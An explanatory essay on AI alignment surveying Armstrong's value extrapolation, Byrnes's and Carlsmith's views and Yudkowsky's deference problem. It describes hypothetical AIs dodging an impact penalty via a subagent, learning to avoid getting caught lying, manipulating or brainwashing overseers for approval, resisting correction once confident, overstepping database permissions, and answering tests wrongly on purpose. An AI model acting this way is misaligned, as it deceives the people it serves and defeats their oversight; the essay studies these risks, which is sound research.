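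Developers also use written principles to guide models in cases that no training example covers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives reasons for many of its principles, and OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. A reason can distinguish between interpretations that fit the training examples equally well. For instance, a model might learn to recommend a doctor whenever someone mentions a symptom, either because the person may need an examination or because the company may be sued. These reasons support the same answer in most conversations, but not when the person writing is a doctor who has already examined the patient.

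A ranking helps when two principles of different rank conflict, but not when they have the same rank or when one principle has two plausible readings. In those cases the model has to extend the principle. The inoculation experiments suggest that it might follow the principle and its reasons in conversations that resemble its training and ignore them elsewhere, as the models trained on fish recipes behaved well until a prompt mentioned the sea. To check for this, testers would have to put the same dilemma in many settings, such as a medical chat, a program and a piece of fiction, and see whether the model resolves it the same way.

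## What changes when the system is more capable than its overseers

Most ways of handling a splintered concept depend on a person who understands the options and has an opinion about which is better. A radiologist chooses between two detectors, a game designer chooses between two images, and a tester compares a model's answers to the same dilemma in a medical chat and in a piece of fiction. Armstrong wants his programme to work for AI systems far more capable than anyone who could check them, and it is less clear what a person could contribute in that case.

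### Why limits on power need concepts too

Armstrong claims that solving value extrapolation is necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. To argue that it is necessary, he starts with schemes that try to make an AI safe without teaching it what people value, for example by limiting its power or side effects.

One such scheme, attainable utility preservation, penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

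Σᵣ |*Q*ᵣ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵣ(*s*, ∅)|.

The sum runs over a set of test rewards *r*, ∅ means doing nothing, and *Q*ᵣ is how much of reward *r* the AI could later earn. Suppose an AI that does nothing could earn 5 of one test reward and 8 of another. If it buys a factory, it could earn 50 and 30, so the penalty is 45 + 22 = 67. The penalty discourages the AI from gaining power.

Armstrong constructed, with some difficulty, a situation where the formula fails because of a subagent, a second AI that acts for the first. For example, a very powerful subagent could work only on the first AI's main task and refuse all other requests. The first AI could still earn only 5 and 8 of the test rewards, so the penalty would be zero, even though it had released a powerful new agent into the world. The formula matches the ordinary concept of power in typical situations, but not when the AI creates a subagent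 like this.

Armstrong concludes that these schemes need an AI that can extend the concept of power. He thinks the same is true of side effects, low impact and corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to accept correction. A useful AI has to change the world, so its designers can forbid only large or dangerous changes, and what counts as large or dangerous depends on what people care about. Deleting one line of a patient's record could be fatal, for example, while opening a window matters to almost nobody even though it moves an enormous number of air molecules.

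One critic accepted that any realistic safe AI will contain some information about human values, but called this a very weak conclusion, since GPT-3 already contained a great deal of such information, possibly more than the critic did. The objection is fair, because if an AI can learn enough about danger from reading, its designers may not need a general solution to value extrapolation. The subagent example supports the narrower claim that a safety measure based on a fixed formula can fail wherever the formula doesn't match the concept.

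Armstrong also claims that skill in handling splintered concepts, together with some basic information about human values, would be almost enough to align even a very powerful AI, though he doesn't say he can prove it. In his AXRP interview, he says alignment would have to be possible in theory if there were a "true essence" of human value for an AI to discover, but he denies that there is one. Without it, no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or must fail.

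He believes an AI could safely extend human judgments to extreme new situations, but considers this mainly a question for experiments. Success with images wouldn't be enough to justify using a method on a dangerous AI. He treats those experiments as a way to develop a theory, which he would rely on only if it seemed solid enough.

### Asking as a stopgap

Armstrong's group asks people to choose between extrapolations because its current systems are much less intelligent than humans. Armstrong calls this a practical stopgap and expects it to stop working eventually. He is still more concerned with getting the right extrapolation onto the list people choose from.

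He has several ideas for what could replace the questions:

- An AI could work out what people would say under better conditions, such as with more time or knowledge.
- It could start from people's everyday preferences and fit them to their preferences about preferences, or work in the opposite direction.
- Designers could rule out some candidates in advance with a formal definition of wireheading.

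Armstrong hopes to base that definition on the difference between capturing a measurement, which affects a simple part of the universe, and achieving the real goal, which affects a much larger part. In 2022 he gave a 40% chance that a good enough formula exists. With such a formula, an AI could discard "produce videos of happy people" without asking anyone.

The other ideas replace one extrapolation with another. To predict what a better-informed person would say, an AI needs a concept of "better informed", and that concept can splinter too. Someone who has heard 10,000 hours of arguments from a superhuman debater has more information than before, but we might not trust their conclusions more. Armstrong acknowledges that idealised feedback is a kind of extrapolation and doesn't know which of these approaches would fail first.

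### A flag that nobody can read

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, has long found Armstrong's idea useful. He studies how to align a hypothetical "brain-like" AGI, an artificial general intelligence that learns roughly as the human brain does. In comments on Armstrong's work, he was cautiously optimistic that such a system could produce competing hypotheses and detect conflicts between them, but much less sure what should happen once it detects a conflict.

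An image classifier can show a person two pictures. An AGI might instead detect that one immensely complicated concept in its world model has stopped occurring with another, and neither concept may have a name or a picture. Its alert might be "pattern 48,112 no longer occurs with pattern 90,377", which no overseer could answer. Byrnes doesn't know how to write a program that turns such an alert into a sensible question.

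The AGI could use its own intelligence to explain the conflict in terms people could understand, and it would have a reason to do so if it wanted to learn what they want. Byrnes points out that the question would then no longer be a safety feature for that part of the AGI's motivation. For example, an AGI that wanted its overseers' approval might describe the conflict in whatever way was most likely to get it.

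The question can still be useful, since a well-meaning AGI with a gap in its knowledge could ask about the gap and learn something. But it isn't an independent safeguard, because it wouldn't work if the AGI's motivation were faulty.

Researchers could try to translate the system's concepts by studying its internal activity. Joe Carlsmith, who has written the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, notes that such work often finds representations people can understand. He adds that selection effects limit this evidence. Researchers are more likely to notice and publish the concepts they recognise, so their successes are weak evidence about the concepts they can't interpret.

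### Keep training or stop

Byrnes describes a more general dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). A brain-like AGI would have one learning process that improves its model of the world and another that adjusts its desires to match its reward function. For example, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates only a person's model of the world, while trying a new hobby and loving it gives them a new desire.

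Any reward function the designers can write will have flaws. If they let the second process continue indefinitely, the AGI's desires will come to fit those flaws as well as the intended goal. For example, if the reward depends on human approval, the AGI could learn to get approval by threatening people. This is called specification gaming, and wireheading is one form of it.

Alternatively, the designers could stop adjusting the AGI's desires while they still seem good. The AGI would have to keep learning about the world to be useful, so the concepts its desires are expressed in would keep changing. It would encounter new cases that its old desires don't settle, and the reward would no longer settle them either. Byrnes considers concept extrapolation the major danger of stopping.

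More training helps only if the reward is still correct in the new cases. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in some CoinRun training levels, the reward was still correct, so more training helped. An AI rewarded based on carbon dioxide sensor readings would learn the wrong lesson from further training once it could tamper with the sensors.

Byrnes doubts that stopping training at the right moment would avoid both problems. Early stopping works in ordinary machine learning when a system learns the simple, true pattern before the noise, but an AGI may not learn good desires first. Both "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" require it to model other people's beliefs, so the first isn't obviously simpler. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn the second earlier, because people visibly react when they catch a lie.

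Byrnes also considers allowing only certain updates. Human compassion may work this way. People learn to care about others by being with them and mostly don't unlearn it when those others are absent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), however, Byrnes says he had overstated the connection between limiting updates and kindness. He now thinks that limiting updates by itself produces things like phobias, and that it matters more to point the reward at the right thing, such as the belief that someone else is happy.

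He still finds both sides of the dilemma unacceptable, but if forced to choose, he would mostly keep updating, as people do throughout their lives. He would rely on the AGI to anticipate how its values might change and to protect the important ones. This approach depends on the AGI already having good values, so it would help preserve a successful extrapolation but doesn't show how to get one.

### Why "human flourishing" seems easy to extend

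One proposal is for designers to find the concept "human flourishing" inside an AGI, make it strongly desirable to the AGI, and then prevent that desire from changing. Byrnes earlier proposed a version of this but has become more pessimistic about it.

If the AGI could persuade an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, doing so might make the person happier but cut them off from their community and from what they consider most important. It would therefore fit some parts of "flourishing" and conflict with others. A human would think about it longer and consult their feelings. Byrnes isn't sure what an AGI would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept with new ones that carry no desire, and become indifferent.

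People may underestimate this problem because "flourishing" partly means "good". When you ask whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, you consult your whole moral sense, so the result seems right to you. An AGI with the same word attached to a pattern in its model has no access to your moral sense. Byrnes therefore expects it to make mistakes that people would find surprisingly blatant.

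One answer is that language models already give sensible opinions about strange futures. Byrnes replies that these cases aren't truly out-of-distribution, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. By contrast, the modern world would have been out-of-distribution for an ancient Egyptian.

A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that Claude Opus can reason about somewhat unfamiliar cases with moral intuitions absorbed from text and training. The reader also thought that much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, not even people who saw slaves suffer every day. If inborn social instincts didn't make people object, an AGI may not need a copy of them to extend moral concepts well.

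Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about this wrongly. He agreed that today's language models are basically fine, mainly, he thought, because they imitate human writing. He is concerned about later systems, which he expects to rely more on reinforcement learning and perhaps not to imitate people at all. His argument therefore applies less strongly to language models than to the brain-like AGI he has in mind.

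It might be safer to give an AGI a goal so precise that it can't splinter. Byrnes doesn't dismiss this research, but he knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future the AGI could create, be safe for a powerful system to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other, dangerous AGIs. The number of gold atoms, for example, is precise enough, but an AGI that pursued only gold would have no use for people.

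He also doubts that caution would be enough. An AGI that stays within familiar situations would have to compete with others that don't, and he sees no way for it to stop them.

It is also uncertain how bad the failures would be. Some researchers expect an AGI with badly extended concepts to wipe out humanity, while others expect gradual decline or a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards the more extreme outcomes but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

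### Deference that runs out

Some plans for making an AI accept correction rely on its uncertainty about its goal. If the AI doesn't know what people want, it has a reason to listen to them. Yudkowsky objects that this reason disappears as the AI learns what they want, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose an AI has a plan to reorganise a hospital. The plan scores 10 if the designers meant goal A and −10 if they meant goal B, and leaving the hospital alone scores 0. If the AI considers the goals equally likely, a truthful answer about which one the designers meant is worth 5 points.

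After watching people for years, the AI is 99% sure of A. The plan now has an expected score of 9.8, and an answer would raise that by only 0.1. If the staff order the AI to stop and it fully expected the order, it learns nothing new, so it calculates that obeying would lower its expected score by 9.8 points.

This does no harm if the designers really meant A and the staff are mistaken. But suppose the designers meant a third goal, C, which was never on the AI's list, and the plan scores −100 under C. No observation can raise the probability of a goal that the AI doesn't consider, so it still calculates 9.8 and treats the staff's objections as mistakes. The designers could try to change how the AI interprets people, but it would expect the changed version to score worse by its present standard, so it would have a reason to resist the change.

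Armstrong said on AXRP that an AI with the real human value function would know to trust human feedback exactly when the feedback pointed towards that function. He doesn't want an AI to reason this way from the beginning, but he wants its changes of goal to look, in retrospect, like the results of learning. He contrasts this with many approaches to corrigibility, including some of his own, which remove one goal, install another and try to prevent the bad effects of the switch.

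If value extrapolation works as Armstrong hopes, the AI will have less and less reason to defer, and its safety will depend on whether the right extrapolation was among its candidates. Yudkowsky's problem therefore strengthens Armstrong's case for working on the list of candidates first. It also means that designers can't rely on the AI's uncertainty to protect them if the list is wrong.

### Choosing the answer by choosing the question

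The hospital example assumes that the AI doesn't influence people's answers. A capable system could lead people to either answer without saying anything false, by choosing how to present the case. Armstrong observes that people's feelings about equality depend heavily on the situation, and that the way a story is presented can make almost any behaviour seem fair or unfair.

Persuasive wording can make an overseer's answer almost useless as evidence of their values. Suppose an AI considers it equally likely that an overseer's values favour a plan or oppose it. With neutral wording, the overseer says yes 90% of the time if their values favour the plan and 10% of the time if they oppose it. A yes then raises the probability that their values favour the plan from 50% to 90%. With very persuasive wording, the overseer says yes 95% of the time if their values favour the plan and 90% of the time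 if they oppose it, so a yes raises the probability only to about 51%.

An AI has a reason to word its questions neutrally if it wants to know the truth, but persuasively if it wants a yes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that rewarding approval causes trouble whether the approval is immediate or eventual. An AI that wants immediate approval tells people what they want to hear, and one that wants their eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. Even an AI that takes pride in being helpful might flatter people, because many people don't find repeated disagreement helpful.

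Byrnes's current favourite plan is to build an AGI that cares about finding the truth and shares it even when people would rather not hear it. He favours it because the alternatives seem even worse, but he expects it to fail. The overseers might ignore the AGI's advice, and an AGI with slightly wrong motives might be able to convince them of anything.

### Questions people haven't settled

Even an AI that never manipulates anyone will face cases where people have no settled view to report. Armstrong's favourite example is a genetically engineered, human-like race whose members strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Respect for their wishes conflicts with concern for their welfare, and our existing values don't clearly determine which should take priority. Armstrong thinks we could develop values for such cases, but only with some work.

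The result of extrapolating a concept might depend on where we started. Armstrong calls legal equality a successful distillation of people's varied feelings about fairness that kept some and left out others. He says that if we discarded the idea and tried to rebuild it from the same feelings, we might end up with something quite different. A concept may have several reasonable extrapolations, and an AI that decides which cases people think about first could affect which one they reach.

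Byrnes describes a second dilemma, which is whether the AI's designers should permanently fix some present values, such as the belief that torture is bad. Fixed values prevent moral progress and may fail when knowledge or technology changes radically, but if designers fix nothing, they can't predict what values the AI will eventually have. People face the same dilemma about their descendants, though they have had centuries to adjust to most changes in their values. A capable AI could bring about many such changes in a short time, before people had decided what they thought of the first one.

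### When the system knows and disregards

An AI may also understand what a concept covers and still act against it. For example, an agent that has permission to change one database might change another because it misunderstood the permission, or because the change helped it finish the task. A clearer definition could fix the misunderstanding but wouldn't stop an agent that already knew it lacked permission.

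If a model strays outside its authorised scope in a test, that alone doesn't show whether it misjudged the limits or ignored them. A tester could separately describe the same actions to the model and ask which were allowed. Correct answers would make it less likely that the model didn't understand the concept, though it might still have failed to apply it while working. The test wouldn't work if the model gave wrong answers on purpose.

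Armstrong's claim that value extrapolation is almost sufficient leaves little room for an AI to disregard the extended concept, because he assumes that concept is the AI's goal. But producing the right reward function doesn't guarantee that the AI will be motivated by it. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the critic and the network that chose the moves had learned different proxies. Designers therefore need to extend the concept correctly and ensure it controls what the system does.

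### Concepts learned early

Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because language models have some understanding of honesty, helpfulness and harm before anyone trains them to be good assistants. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of human history nobody had that concept.

Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. He argues only that early understanding makes it more likely that training will build motivations out of human concepts. He also points out that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour in many situations unlike the training examples. He says that people who count a model's strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard should also count its ordinary successes as evidence that alignment is easier.

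The demand for human-like concepts is reasonable, but such concepts aren't always good ones. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code seemed to extend their training examples to malice, a familiar human concept. Carlsmith himself notes that the worrying behaviour seen so far mostly involves goals or characters that people can recognise. Human-like concepts may make a system's failures easier to understand without making them less harmful.

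### Rejecting bad plans without perfect concepts

Carlsmith also replies that a safe AI may not need exactly human concepts. He accepts that if an AI optimised the long-term future as hard as it could for slightly wrong values, the result would probably be worthless to us. But he thinks we should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that a refusal can tolerate more error.

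He imagines one AI that values honesty and another that values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. The two might disagree about some bizarre cases and still agree in every situation where a lie could help an AI take over. Two people can likewise have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be trustworthy. The difference adds uncertainty, but it doesn't by itself make the second AI dangerous.

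Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. A classifier can be reliable enough for practical use even though its concept of a cat differs from ours in unusual cases. The image it rates most cat-like might look nothing like a cat.

Suppose there are a million possible plans, and an AI's concept of safety wrongly approves 1,000 of them. If the concept is used only as a filter, and someone proposes a plan at random, the chance that it is one of those 1,000 is 0.1%. The same error is far more dangerous when the concept is the AI's goal, because if the AI searches all million plans for the one with the highest safety score, and the flawed plans have the highest scores, it will certainly choose one of them.

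But a capable agent doesn't propose plans at random. If it wants something and the filter blocks its best plan, it has a reason to look for the next best plan that the filter allows, and that may be one of the 1,000 mistakes. Carlsmith recognises this problem, and adds that a rule against lying may have too little weight to stop a tempting lie, or so much that the AI becomes too cautious to be useful. A change in how the AI understands the world could also splinter its concept of lying.

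For these reasons, he doesn't rely on motivation alone, and would also restrict the AI's opportunities to do harm, so that it has fewer plans to search and a higher risk of failure. He is thinking mainly of AIs capable enough to speed up alignment research, but not so capable that they could take over easily. He thinks it might work to rely on the motives of AIs that are smarter than people and have strange drives, but it seems extremely dangerous to him.

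Whether this is enough depends partly on how long that intermediate stage lasts. Carlsmith hopes that instruction-following AIs will do a great deal of safety research before much stronger systems arrive. Byrnes assumes that once one group has built a brain-like AGI, others will follow within a year or two at most, possibly within months. He also expects there to be straightforward ways to make the first one far more powerful. On that schedule, researchers might have little time to learn from a system whose answers they could still check.
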